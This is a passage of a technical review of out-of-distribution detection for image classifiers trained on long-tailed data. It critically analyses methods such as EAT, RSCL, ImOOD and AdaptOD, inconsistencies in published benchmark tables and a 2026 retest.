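The method deals with tail rejection through the training images. It cuts a patch from a tail image $x^f$ and pastes it onto a background $x^b$, which is either an auxiliary outlier or a head-class image:

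$$\tilde x = M \odot x^b + (1 - M) \odot x^f$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the background stays visible and 0 where the patch goes, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The composite keeps the tail label, so a truck pasted onto a carpet is still labelled "truck", and the network can no longer use the background to tell trucks from outliers. But if the patch covers a quarter of the image, the other three quarters show something else, and the patch may miss the truck altogether. Wei, Wang and Zhang therefore give these composites a weight of only 0.05. Afterwards, they fine-tune the output layers on familiar images alone with logit-adjusted cross-entropy.

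They also give a theoretical reason for the changing labels. Each outlier adds a kind of noise to the gradient of the classification loss, and with several outlier classes, the direction of that noise depends on the label. They say this dependence helps training escape poor solutions. The argument doesn't involve class frequency, so it can't explain why the method would help on long-tailed data in particular.

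| Training set | AUROC | Familiar images rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 92.87 | 28.83% | 81.31% |
| CIFAR100-LT | 75.45 | 64.01% | 46.23% |
| ImageNet-LT | 69.84 | 87.63% | 46.79% |

The rejection rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, so they aren't comparable with COCL's FPR95. On the two CIFAR sets, these AUROCs are about a point higher than those He and colleagues list for EAT in their comparison with PATT. With the original figures, PATT's lead on CIFAR100-LT shrinks from 1.84 points to 0.80, and EAT is 1.25 points ahead on CIFAR10-LT.

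Wei, Wang and Zhang also counted how many familiar images were both accepted and correctly labelled at that strict threshold. On CIFAR100-LT, the count was 2,540 of 10,000 with their method, against 2,215 with outlier exposure. About three quarters of familiar images were still rejected or mislabelled.

The ablation uses SVHN as the only outlier set.

| Version | CIFAR10-LT AUROC | CIFAR100-LT AUROC |
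|---|---|---|
| Without self-assigned outlier labels | 84.91 | 74.04 |
| Without fine-tuning | 96.10 | 81.77 |
| Without pasted images | 96.62 | 79.52 |
| One output layer instead of three | 97.08 | 80.70 |
| Full EAT | 97.92 | 83.11 |

The outlier classes appear to matter most by far, but the version without them is a weak baseline. It scores well below the 95.10 and 77.61 that Wang and colleagues measured for plain outlier exposure with the same outliers. The comparison also doesn't show that several outlier classes are better than one. Performance changed little across the numbers of classes that Wei, Wang and Zhang tried, though three did slightly better on CIFAR10-LT.

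A separate experiment supports the need for outlier training. In tests by Wei, Wang and Zhang, two strong long-tailed classifiers, RIDE and GLMC, had accuracies of 48.49% and 54.51% but AUROCs of only 66.18 and 65.01, so the more accurate classifier was slightly worse at detecting outliers. Adding EAT, which trains with outliers, raised the AUROCs to 72.41 and 73.07 and lowered the accuracies by 0.6 and 2.2 points.

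### RSCL

Refined separate class learning (RSCL), by Feng and colleagues, returns to a single outlier class and separate losses for head and tail classes. It changes the temperature in the contrastive losses and the choice of auxiliary outliers, both of which earlier methods held constant.

The temperature of class $c$ falls over the course of training:

$$\tau_c = \tau \left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{e}{E}}\,\sqrt{\hat n_c}\right), \qquad \hat n_c = \frac{n_c}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_j^2}}$$

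Here $e$ is the current epoch, $E$ is the total number of epochs, $n_c$ is the number of training images in the class and $\tau$ is 0.1. On CIFAR10-LT, every class starts near 0.1. By the end of training, the value is 0.011 for airplane, 0.058 for cat, 0.068 for deer and 0.091 for truck.

In the head-class loss, each outlier $x'$ is an anchor. Its positive is a prototype $\tilde w$, which a small network computes from the weight vector of the outlier class, and its negatives are the head images $h$ in the batch:

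$$\ell_{\text{head}}(x') = -\log \frac{e^{z(x')\cdot \tilde w/\tau}}{e^{z(x')\cdot \tilde w/\tau} + \sum_{h} e^{z(x')\cdot z(h)/\tau_{c(h)}}}$$

By the end of training, the low temperature for airplanes makes this loss push an outlier strongly away from any airplane image it even slightly resembles. Suppose an outlier has a similarity of 0.8 to the prototype and 0.1 to a single head image. The loss is about 0.001 at the start of training. At the end, it is 1.70 if the head image is an airplane and 0.002 if it is a cat. The strong push disappears once the similarity to the airplane is zero or negative. Of all the losses in this group of methods, this one targets the largest classes most directly.

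The tail loss is a contrastive loss with tail images and tail prototypes as anchors:

$$\ell_{\text{tail}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p \in P(x)} \log \frac{e^{z(x)\cdot z(p)/\tau_y}}{\sum_{a} e^{z(x)\cdot z(a)/\tau_y} + \sum_{x'} e^{z(x)\cdot z(x')/\tau}}$$

The sum over $a$ covers the other tail images, and the sum over $x'$ covers the outliers, which keep the constant temperature. A simple case suggests that the falling temperature can weaken the pull within each tail class, although Feng and colleagues say that it strengthens it. With one positive at a similarity of 0.8 and one outlier at 0.7, the loss is 0.31 when both temperatures are 0.1. When the temperature for deer has fallen to 0.068, the loss is 0.008, and both the pull toward the positive and the push away from the outlier have almost vanished. The lower temperature inflates the positive's term but not the outlier's, so the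 loss is as small as if the deer were already well separated from the outlier. The benefit of class-wise temperatures may therefore come mostly from the head-class loss.

For the choice of outliers, RSCL draws three times as many candidates as it needs and scores each by the probability it gives to tail classes, computed over the familiar classes only:

$$S(x') = 1 - \sum_{c \in H} p_c(x')$$

(The published formula has a logarithm before each probability, which contradicts the description in the text.) It sorts the candidates by this score and divides them into three equal groups: similar to tail classes, neutral, and similar to head classes. Each batch draws equal numbers from the three groups during the first three quarters of training and only neutral outliers during the last quarter.

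If the selection within each group is random, the equal mixture gives, on average, the same outliers as taking the whole batch at random, because it takes a third of the batch from each third of a random sample. Most of the benefit should then come from the last quarter of training. The neutral group is neutral only relative to the other candidates. The network that Choi and colleagues trained on CIFAR10-LT without outliers assigned 74% of auxiliary images to the four largest classes. Such a network would still label most of the neutral group as head classes. Training on those images late could reduce head-class bias, though for a different reason from the one given.

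The ablation on CIFAR100-LT gives AUROC and the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

| Version | AUROC | Familiar images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier class only | 73.93 | 64.90% |
| Plus head and tail losses | 74.15 | 65.81% |
| Plus outlier selection | 75.29 | 63.33% |
| Plus class-wise temperatures, without selection | 75.23 | 64.88% |
| Full RSCL | 76.11 | 62.86% |

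Separate losses for head and tail classes barely help here until Feng and colleagues add the two refinements, each of which improves the result by about 1 point. The exact form of the temperature also matters, since removing its square roots lowers AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 93.46 to 92.15.

Feng and colleagues compare RSCL with other methods that use outlier classes, including TSCL.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
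|---|---|---|---|
| EAT, without fine-tuning | 90.98 | 72.97 | 69.55 |
| COCL, without calibration | 91.66 | 74.68 | 72.10 |
| TSCL | 92.06 | 74.08 | 75.04 |
| RSCL | 93.46 | 76.11 | 78.90 |

Feng and colleagues left fine-tuning and calibration out of their comparison because RSCL uses neither, so it is a fair test of the training losses but not of the complete methods. They add that RSCL still detects outliers better than the original versions of COCL and EAT. That is wrong for AUROC on CIFAR100-LT, where Miao and colleagues report 78.25 for COCL with calibration, 2.1 points above RSCL. On CIFAR10-LT the two differ by only 0.2 points. RSCL's lead on ImageNet-LT is much larger, but plain energy exposure scores 75.57 there in Feng and colleagues' table and 69.43 in Miao and colleagues', so the experimental conditions differ too. Nobody has reported RSCL with COCL's calibration, which would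 be easy to add because it needs only the class sizes and the logits.

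## Correcting the detection score for class frequency

COCL's calibration divides by the class prior in the formula for its outlier class, so it works only with detectors that have an outlier class. ImOOD, by Liu and colleagues, works with any detector whose score can be converted into a probability that the input is familiar. It is based on a theorem about how that probability would change if all the familiar classes were equally common.

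### The bias term in ImOOD

The method multiplies the detector's output, $P(\text{familiar} \mid x)$, by the classifier's output, $P(y \mid x, \text{familiar})$, which is the probability of class $y$ if the input is familiar. The product, $P(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the input is familiar and belongs to class $y$. If the detector gives 0.8 and the classifier gives 0.9 for airplane, the product for airplane is 0.72, and the products for all ten classes add up to 0.8.

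The theorem is

$$P^{\text{bal}}(\text{familiar} \mid x) = \beta(x)\, P(\text{familiar} \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{K} \gamma_y(x)\, \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{familiar})}{P(y)}$$

The superscript "bal" marks probabilities under equally common classes, and $P(y)$ is the class prior $\pi_y$. The remaining factor, $\gamma_y(x) = \frac{1}{K} P^{\text{bal}}(x \mid y) / P(x \mid y)$, compares how likely the image is within class $y$ in balanced and in imbalanced data. If trucks look the same in both, this factor is $1/K$ for the truck class, or 0.1 with ten classes.

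The proof takes four steps:

1. Write Bayes' rule for both situations: $P(y \mid x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)/P(x)$, and $P^{\text{bal}}(y \mid x) = P^{\text{bal}}(x \mid y)\,\frac{1}{K}/P^{\text{bal}}(x)$.
2. Divide the balanced equation by the imbalanced one and assume that $P^{\text{bal}}(x) = P(x)$. This gives $P^{\text{bal}}(y \mid x) = \gamma_y(x)\,P(y \mid x)/P(y)$.
3. Replace $P(y \mid x)$ by $P(y \mid x, \text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar} \mid x)$.
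4. Add up over the classes. The left side becomes $P^{\text{bal}}(\text{familiar} \mid x)$, and $P(\text{familiar} \mid x)$ comes out of the sum.

With $\gamma$ fixed at $1/K$, $\beta$ is the average of $1/(K\pi_y)$ weighted by the classifier's probabilities. In CIFAR10-LT, an input that the classifier confidently labels airplane has a $\beta$ of 0.248, and one that it confidently labels truck has a $\beta$ of 24.8. The correction therefore scores head-labelled inputs as less familiar and tail-labelled inputs as more familiar, which counters both errors. With balanced classes, $\beta$ is 1 and the score stays the same.

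The correction works for outliers only to the extent that they get head-class labels, as the class-prior argument predicts. An outlier labelled as a truck gets the same boost as a real truck.

### A check with Bayes' rule

The assumption in step 2 is doubtful. $P(x)$ is the overall frequency of images like $x$, counting both familiar images and outliers. If trucks become 25 times as common, truck images turn up more often, so $P^{\text{bal}}(x)$ can't equal $P(x)$ for them. The derivation below, which is not from Liu and colleagues, checks the theorem without that assumption.

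Suppose only the class frequencies change. The overall share of familiar inputs, $\rho$, stays the same, as do the appearance of each class and the distribution of outliers, $P_{\text{out}}(x)$. The odds that an input is familiar are

$$O(x) = \frac{\rho \sum_y \pi_y\, P(x \mid y)}{(1-\rho)\, P_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

With equally common classes, $1/K$ replaces $\pi_y$. Dividing the new odds by the old ones cancels $\rho$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$:

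$$\frac{O^{\text{bal}}(x)}{O(x)} = \frac{\sum_y \frac{1}{K} P(x \mid y)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, P(x \mid j)} = \sum_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{familiar})}{K \pi_y} = r(x)$$

The last step uses Bayes' rule within the familiar classes. The factor $r(x)$ equals $\beta(x)$ with $\gamma$ constant at $1/K$, but it multiplies the odds of familiarity instead of the probability.

The difference is large. The table applies both versions to three inputs whose labels the classifier is sure of.

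| Input | Learned probability | Factor | Odds, before → after | Probability from corrected odds | Probability × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head image | 0.99 | 0.248 | 99 → 24.6 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Outlier labelled as head | 0.90 | 0.248 | 9 → 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Tail image | 0.50 | 24.8 | 1 → 24.8 | 0.96 | 12.4 |

Before the correction, the outlier scores as more familiar than the tail image. After the odds are corrected, the outlier scores below both real images, and a threshold of 0.8 separates it from them. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 12.4 for the tail image, which is impossible for a probability.

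Multiplication also distorts the ranking, so it causes errors even in a detector that needs only a ranking, where an impossible value would be harmless. No airplane can score above 0.248, so any input labelled truck outranks every airplane once its learned probability exceeds 0.01. An outlier labelled truck with a learned probability of 0.05 would score 1.24. Correcting its odds instead gives 0.57, well below the airplane's 0.96.

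The theorem can be made to agree with the odds if $\gamma$ absorbs the missing factor. Writing $p$ for the learned probability of familiarity, the required value is

$$\gamma_y(x) = \frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - p + r(x)\,p}$$

This is 0.39 for the head image, 0.31 for the outlier and 0.008 for the tail image. So $\gamma$ has to depend on the input even when trucks look exactly the same in balanced and imbalanced data.

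Liu and colleagues found that the $\gamma$ their network learns is higher for head-class images than for tail-class ones. They attribute this to errors in the likelihoods. A network trained on few trucks learns the class too narrowly and overestimates $P(x \mid \text{truck})$, which lowers the ratio. The odds calculation gives the same order even when the likelihoods are correct, so the observation doesn't favour their explanation.

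The odds version holds only if the classifier's probabilities reflect the imbalanced training set, which may not be true in ImOOD. Liu and colleagues train the classifier with logit adjustment, so its softmax should already be close to the probabilities for equally common classes. If $\beta$ uses that softmax, dividing by the prior corrects for frequency twice. This makes no difference when the classifier is sure of the label, but it matters for ambiguous inputs. Suppose such a classifier splits an outlier evenly between airplane and truck. The correct factor for its odds is then $1/(K \sum_y \pi_y q_y) = 0.49$, where $q_y$ is the softmax output. The formula for $r$ gives 12.5, which makes the outlier look much more familiar when it should look less familiar.

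### The training loss

ImOOD builds the correction into training. Its standard detector, called BinDisc, is a single extra output node that learns to distinguish familiar images from auxiliary outliers. The node produces a logit $g(x)$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into the probability of familiarity. A further linear layer on the same features produces the $\gamma$ factors. The loss on the detector is a binary cross-entropy (BCE) with a shifted logit:

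$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}\big(g(x) - \Delta(x),\, t\big), \qquad \Delta(x) = \log\big[(\beta(x) - 1)\,e^{g(x)} + \beta(x)\big]$$

Here $t$ is 1 for familiar images and 0 for outliers. The function $g$ itself is meant to learn the balanced probability. At test time the detector uses $\sigma(g(x))$ without $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\Delta$, so the correction adds no computation.

A truck image has a large $\beta$ and a positive $\Delta$. The shift lowers the logit that enters the loss, so the network has to raise $g$. For an outlier labelled airplane, $\Delta$ is negative and the network has to lower $g$ further. Liu and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero whenever it has the wrong sign, so it never works against the ordinary loss.

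Working through the algebra shows two weaknesses. For a familiar image, the loss simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma(g(x)) + \log \beta(x)$$

The added term doesn't contain $g$, so it doesn't change the gradient on $g$ unless the implementation treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes gradients. For a truck with $g = 0$ and $\beta = 24.8$, the term raises the loss from 0.69 to 3.90, but the upward push on the truck's logit rises from 0.50 to 0.98 only if $\Delta$ is treated as a constant. The loss directly counters tail rejection only in that case.

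The other weakness is that $\Delta$ is undefined for some outliers, because the expression inside the logarithm is positive only while $\sigma(g(x))$ is below $\beta(x)$. With a constant $\gamma$ of 0.1, this happens to an outlier confidently labelled airplane once the detector gives it a probability of familiarity above 0.248. These are the outliers that most need correcting. Either the implementation has to clip the expression, or the learned $\gamma$ has to be large enough to keep $\beta$ above the detector's output.

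Correcting the odds in the loss avoids both problems. Multiplying the odds by $r(x)$ adds $\log r(x)$ to the logit, so the shift would be $\Delta(x) = \log r(x)$, or +3.21 for a truck and −1.39 for an airplane. Liu and colleagues did not test this correction, which is logit adjustment applied to the detector instead of the classifier.

A separate loss trains the $\gamma$ factors:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \max\big(0,\ \beta(x)\,\sigma(g(x)) - 1\big)$$

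It lowers $\gamma$ when the corrected probability exceeds 1 and otherwise does nothing. It never compares $\gamma$ with the likelihoods used to define $\gamma$. For an image on which both outputs have high confidence, the limit on $\gamma$ is the class prior, about 0.40 for airplane and 0.004 for truck. This limit alone could make the learned $\gamma$ higher for head classes, which is a third possible explanation for the observed pattern.

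### How much of the gain comes from class frequency

Liu and colleagues tested the components on CIFAR10-LT with the BinDisc detector. In the last two rows, they apply the correction to a trained detector by multiplying its probability by $\beta$.

| Correction | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.06 | 33.39% |
| In training, constant $\gamma$ | 89.75 | 32.67% |
| In training, one learned $\gamma$ per class | 92.04 | 31.24% |
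| In training, learned $\gamma$ that depends on the input | 92.23 | 29.95% |
| At test time only, constant $\gamma$ | 90.34 | 32.10% |
| At test time only, one $\gamma$ per class | 90.86 | 30.80% |

They define FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted, but their FPR95 column probably shows the share of familiar images rejected. Their 34.06% for outlier exposure is close to the figure Wang and colleagues report for familiar images rejected, and far below the figure Miao and colleagues report for outliers accepted.

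With a constant $\gamma$, the correction uses only class frequency. It lowers AUROC by 0.31 points when applied in training and raises it by 0.28 when applied at test time, and both changes are close to the variation between runs. Learning one $\gamma$ per class then adds 2.3 points. Letting $\gamma$ vary with the input, as the odds calculation requires, adds only 0.19 more.

The 2.3-point gain is hard to credit to the frequency theory. In $\beta$, each class prior appears only in the ratio $\gamma_y/\pi_y$. A freely learned $\gamma_y$ can absorb any change to $\pi_y$, so the formula with learned factors allows any set of positive class weights, whether or not they relate to frequency. The prior mainly determines where learning starts. A useful control would keep the learned layer and replace every prior with $1/K$. If that did as well, the gain would come from the flexible weights or from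 the effect of the extra losses on the shared features.

The test-time result for class-wise factors doesn't settle this either. Because $\gamma$ is difficult to estimate without training, Liu and colleagues took the factors from another model trained with ImOOD and fitted a quadratic curve to them across the ten classes. The half-point gain over a constant therefore still relies on learned values, though it does show that these values are useful outside the network that produced them.

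The poor results with constant $\gamma$ come from multiplying probabilities, which ranks almost anything labelled truck above every airplane, so they don't refute the role of class frequency. A detector that adds $\log r(x)$ to its logit would test the theory more fairly, and it needs no training beyond the two existing outputs.

Other results do suggest that the gain comes from correcting for class frequency. Adding ImOOD to PASCL raised AUROC by 1.94 points at an imbalance ratio of 100 and by 0.43 points at a ratio of 50. PASCL alone makes fewer errors at a ratio of 50, which leaves less room for improvement, but the reduction as a share of PASCL's errors also fell, from 22% to 7%.

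Liu and colleagues also repeated their error counts by class. ImOOD wrongly rejected fewer tail images, and it assigned fewer of the outliers it accepted to head classes. They fixed the share of accepted outliers at 5%, so the second change means some errors moved from head classes to other classes. The shift was clearest on ImageNet-LT. They note that the counts remain uneven and attribute this to the shortage of tail images, which correcting the score cannot fix.

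### ImOOD combined with other detectors

Because ImOOD needs only a probability of familiarity, it can use other scores. Liu and colleagues pass each score through a learned linear function, $g(x) = w\,S(x) + b$, and train with the same loss. On CIFAR10-LT, this raised AUROC from 89.91 to 91.52 for outlier exposure, from 90.27 to 91.41 for an energy detector and from 88.26 to 89.30 for Mahalanobis distance. All three gains are smaller than the 2.2-point gain for BinDisc.

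They also added it to two of the methods that shape features for head and tail classes separately.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL | 90.99 | 73.32 | 68.00 |
| PASCL with ImOOD | 92.93 | 74.23 | 74.69 |
| COCL | 93.28 | 78.25 | 73.87 |
| COCL with ImOOD | 93.55 | 78.50 | 75.84 |

On CIFAR10-LT, ImOOD alone reaches 92.23, and adding PASCL raises this by only 0.7 points. The gain over COCL on the two CIFAR sets is about a quarter of a point, comparable to the standard deviation of 0.26 for ImOOD with PASCL. COCL already divides by the class prior at test time, so a small gain would be expected if the two methods correct the same thing.

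The largest gain is PASCL's 6.7 points on ImageNet-LT, but part of it may come from differences in experimental set-up, because the score for PASCL alone is the one Wang and colleagues published. When Liu and colleagues reran COCL on the same dataset, they got 73.87, two points above the 71.85 that Miao and colleagues reported. COCL's gain of 2.0 points is more trustworthy because both results come from the same group.

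The gains also vary between outlier sets, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR10-LT, adding ImOOD to PASCL improved AUROC on all six sets, from 0.9 points on SVHN to 3.4 on Textures. On CIFAR100-LT, three quarters of the total gain came from SVHN, where AUROC rose from 80.19 to 84.20. AUROC fell from 62.33 to 61.53 on CIFAR-10 images, the nearest outliers. The correction depends on the classifier's labels, which are least informative when there are a hundred classes and the outliers resemble several of them.

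One experiment tested outliers that share a background with the familiar images. The training set, WaterBird, has two classes of unequal size, water birds and land birds, and the outliers are scenes from Places that resemble the birds' surroundings. Adding ImOOD to PASCL raised its AUROC from 79.00 to 83.27. A two-class problem is a simple case for a frequency correction, but the result suggests that the benefit isn't limited to the CIFAR classes.

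Liu and colleagues also compared ImOOD with the prior-based scores of Jiang and colleagues, using Jiang's imbalanced ImageNet subset. Those scores use no auxiliary outliers, so for this test ImOOD trained on synthetic ones generated by a technique called VOS. ImOOD's mean AUROC over four outlier sets was 79.5, compared with 76.6 for the prior-based detector. This 2.9-point difference can't be attributed to the frequency correction, because ImOOD trains the network while the prior-based detector only rescores its outputs, and there is no result for VOS without ImOOD.

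### AdaptOD and outliers met in use

All these corrections are fixed once training ends. Liu and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest adapting the detector during testing, as AdaptOD does.

Its training loss addresses a problem with energy exposure, which uses the same margins for every class even though airplane images may easily satisfy a margin that truck images cannot. The loss normalises the energies across classes and images before comparing them. This reduces the advantage of head classes and removes the need to choose the two margins by hand.

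Adaptation then starts from a distribution that describes how the auxiliary outliers relate to the familiar classes. As test inputs arrive, AdaptOD moves this distribution towards those it predicts to be outliers. For example, Choi and colleagues found that a network trained on CIFAR10-LT labelled 8% of auxiliary images as automobiles. If a camera in use kept recording unfamiliar machinery, that share might be 50%, and a detector still using 8% would underestimate how many automobile-like inputs are outliers. An updated distribution would reflect the change without new labels.

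In the reported results, AdaptOD detects outliers better than earlier methods on CIFAR10-LT, CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. The comparison is unequal because AdaptOD learns from the test inputs, while the other methods only score them. Using these inputs is legitimate because they have no labels, but part of AdaptOD's lead may come from this extra information and not from better treatment of class frequency.

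The main risk is that many predicted outliers are familiar images, especially when outliers are rare. On CIFAR10-LT, COCL rejects 69% of outliers and 5% of familiar images. Given 10,000 inputs, half of them outliers, a detector with these rates would reject 3,450 outliers and 250 familiar images, so 7% of its predicted outliers would be familiar images. If only 2% of the inputs were outliers, it would reject 138 outliers and 490 familiar images, and that share would rise to 78%.

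Those wrong predictions would be spread unevenly, because most of the familiar images that detectors reject come from tail classes. The adapted distribution would then shift towards trucks and ships, later trucks would look more like outliers, and rejecting them would shift the distribution further. Adaptation could therefore increase tail rejection when outliers are rare, as they usually are outside benchmarks. The ImageNet-LT test, by contrast, has 50,000 outliers and 50,000 familiar images.

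The normalised energy loss makes the initial predictions on tail images more reliable, which should reduce this risk but can't remove it. A system that adapts also has no fixed error rate, because its decision on an image depends on the inputs that came before. An operator could limit the damage by adapting only to inputs with very low familiarity scores, but that would exclude the outliers near the threshold, including those that resemble head classes.

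## How the corrections compare under common tests

Most papers on head-class bias use the same long-tailed training sets and test outliers, so several papers put published results in one table and rank them. However, some columns in these tables combine figures that measure different things.

### Mixed definitions in published tables

Miao and colleagues warn that they define FPR95 differently from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues measure the share of familiar images rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, which is 33.36% for PASCL on CIFAR10-LT. Miao and colleagues measure the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, which is 42.90% for PASCL on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues define FPR95 as Miao and colleagues do, but their table takes 33.36% for PASCL from Wang and colleagues and 30.88% for COCL from Miao and colleagues.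 COCL therefore appears to lead by 2.5 points, but its lead is 12 points when both methods are measured by Miao and colleagues' definition.

On CIFAR100-LT, the mixture reverses the order of the two methods. It also affects the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positives that are found, so the area depends on whether familiar images or outliers count as positive.

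| Measure on CIFAR100-LT | PASCL | COCL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images rejected when 95% of outliers are caught | 67.44% | – |
| Outliers accepted when 95% of familiar images pass | 79.38% | 74.09% |
| FPR95 as listed by Liu and colleagues | 67.44% | 74.09% |
| Precision-recall area, familiar images positive | 74.84 | 79.37 |
| Precision-recall area, outliers positive | 67.18 | 73.58 |
| Precision-recall area as listed by Liu and colleagues | 67.18 | 79.37 |

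COCL is better than PASCL on every measure available for both, but the combined table makes its FPR95 look worse and its precision-recall area look 12 points higher. The real difference in area is 4.5 or 6.4 points, depending on the definition. The combined table also lists an FPR95 of 73.10% for balanced energy regularisation on CIFAR100-LT, where Miao and colleagues give 74.86%. This is probably a copying error, because their table has 73.10 in the neighbouring column, as the precision-recall area with outliers positive.

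AUROC results for the same method vary between papers, even though the metric has only one definition. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 69.93 for COCL on ImageNet-LT, compared with the 71.85 and 73.87 already given. This 3.9-point range is larger than many of the published differences between methods.

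Liu and colleagues reran COCL from its released code because its ImageNet-LT results, especially the precision-recall areas, did not fit those published for PASCL. The areas probably differ because the tests used different proportions of familiar images and outliers. A detector that guesses at random has a precision-recall area equal to the share of positives in the test. In Miao and colleagues' table, MSP is only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 55.78, and its areas are 35.60 with familiar images positive and 74.18 with outliers positive. These values suggest that about 70% of their test images were outliers, whereas Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar images and outliers. Changing the proportions alone does not change AUROC, so it cannot explain the three different AUROCs for COCL.

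### The 2026 retest

Peng and colleagues run the methods themselves instead of copying results. They train each network, freeze it and apply the same six scores: energy, MSP and four versions of the Mahalanobis distance, including their own HPM. Of the seven networks, six use specialised training, and the other is a plain network trained for 200 epochs with logit-adjusted cross-entropy and no outliers.

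In 2025, Xuan Zhang and colleagues published DARL, a specialised method for reducing gradient conflicts. Two losses conflict when a training step that lowers one tends to raise the other. Suppose the gradient of the classification loss is (1, 0) and that of an outlier loss is (−0.8, 0.6). A small step against the first gradient alone lowers the classification loss at a rate of 1, but a step against their sum lowers it at a rate of only 0.2. Long-tailed data could worsen these conflicts for tail classes, whose images resemble outliers, because classification pulls their features in one direction and outlier training pushes similar features in another.

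The table gives AUROC for networks trained without auxiliary outliers, with classification accuracy on CIFAR100-LT in the last column.

| Network | CIFAR10-LT, energy | CIFAR10-LT, HPM | CIFAR100-LT, energy | CIFAR100-LT, HPM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATT | 90.17 | 86.78 | 80.29 | 82.61 | 51.33% |
| DARL | 77.20 | 88.72 | 62.17 | 79.31 | 56.63% |
| PASCL | 87.08 | 88.89 | 76.20 | 79.30 | 50.88% |
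| Plain | 85.06 | 85.67 | 73.44 | 78.35 | 51.91% |
| COCL | 76.38 | 70.58 | 70.04 | 76.86 | 45.99% |
| AdaptOD | 73.87 | 79.36 | 70.96 | 72.82 | 35.86% |
| EAT | 65.39 | 65.58 | 63.60 | 70.09 | 41.39% |

The plain network does well on these small images. With HPM on CIFAR100-LT, it is about one point behind DARL and PASCL and 4.3 points behind PATT, which has the best result of any combination of network and score on that dataset. The choice of score can matter more than the training method. On CIFAR100-LT, DARL is 11 points behind the plain network with energy but one point ahead with HPM.

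The plain network achieves 87% of PATT's improvement over random guessing, which scores an AUROC of 50. Peng and colleagues put the plain network's AUROC at roughly 95% of PATT's, the best result, but that ratio overstates how close the two are because it includes the 50 points that guessing would score.

They also rank the networks by an efficiency score, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of best AUROC to training time. The plain network has the highest score on CIFAR100-LT, 3.08, against 2.03 for PATT. These scores imply that PATT took about 12 times as long to train. That comparison is useful, but the score gives too little weight to detection. A network whose detector is no better than chance would rank above the plain network, with a score of 3.19, if it trained in half the time.

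### Larger images in the retest

The result is very different on ImageNet-100-LT, where the outliers are other ImageNet classes. PASCL with HPM reaches an AUROC of 88.26, compared with 63.47 for the plain network. PATT, COCL and EAT range from 74.92 to 81.45, with or without auxiliary outliers.

COCL trained with outliers has an AUROC 18 points higher than the plain network's despite its lower accuracy (42.45% against 46.40%), so weak classification does not explain this gap. Unequal training time may explain part of it. The efficiency scores imply that PASCL took about 33 times as long to train as the plain network here, compared with 4.5 times as long on CIFAR100-LT. But COCL took less than four times as long as the plain network, so a large improvement does not require as much training time as PASCL used. Training the plain network for longer would show how much of the gap comes from training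 time and how much from the specialised losses.

The ImageNet-100-LT test includes only two scores, HPM and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. It omits the energy score, which worked almost as well as HPM for the plain network on CIFAR10-LT. If energy worked better than HPM on ImageNet-100-LT, the plain network would look less weak.

### How closely the reruns match the original methods

Peng and colleagues proposed HPM, so their choices of settings and baselines may favour it. More importantly, their retest compares networks under shared scores, not the complete methods as published. COCL and EAT normally detect outliers using the probability of an outlier class, which none of the six scores uses. With auxiliary outliers on CIFAR10-LT, EAT's best AUROC in the retest is 79.57, compared with a published 92.87. Some of this difference may come from the test outliers, since Peng and colleagues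 follow the OpenOOD benchmark rather than SC-OOD.

The retested version of PASCL differs even more from the original. PASCL's contrastive loss pushes tail images away from auxiliary outliers, but the retest includes only a version trained without outliers. That version classifies CIFAR10-LT with 85.78% accuracy, nearly 9 points above the published 77.08%, so other parts of the training must also have changed. A good result for this network is not direct evidence for PASCL's treatment of outliers. The same caution applies to DARL, which was also retested only without outliers. If DARL works by reducing a conflict between classification and outlier training, this version has no such conflict to reduce.

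At the other extreme, AdaptOD trained with outliers has an accuracy of 57.57% on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 72.34% for an ordinary classifier in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The low accuracy suggests a problem with the rerun, which may also explain AdaptOD's poor detection results.

### Dependence on auxiliary outliers

For four methods, the retest includes versions trained with and without auxiliary outliers. The table gives each network's best AUROC over the scores tested.

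| Method | CIFAR10-LT, with / without | CIFAR100-LT, with / without | ImageNet-100-LT, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATT | 86.25 / 90.17 | 81.41 / 82.61 | 81.04 / 80.04 |
| COCL | 89.75 / 76.38 | 73.46 / 76.86 | 81.45 / 77.70 |
| EAT | 79.57 / 68.16 | 68.04 / 70.09 | 80.18 / 74.92 |
| AdaptOD | 77.75 / 79.36 | 67.22 / 72.82 | – |

Auxiliary outliers help COCL and EAT a great deal on CIFAR10-LT, but all four methods do worse with them on CIFAR100-LT. These results probably understate the benefit for COCL and EAT, because outlier training mainly affects how those networks use an outlier class, which the scores leave out. The results still suggest that outlier training does not reliably improve a network's features, even when it adds a useful output.

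The auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR sets usually come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators withdrew the dataset in 2020, after other researchers found offensive images in it and slurs among its category labels, and asked people to delete their copies. Wang, Choi, Miao, Liu and Udayangani and their colleagues all used it in work published after that. New researchers therefore can't reproduce these results from an official copy, and using a different dataset would change the comparison.

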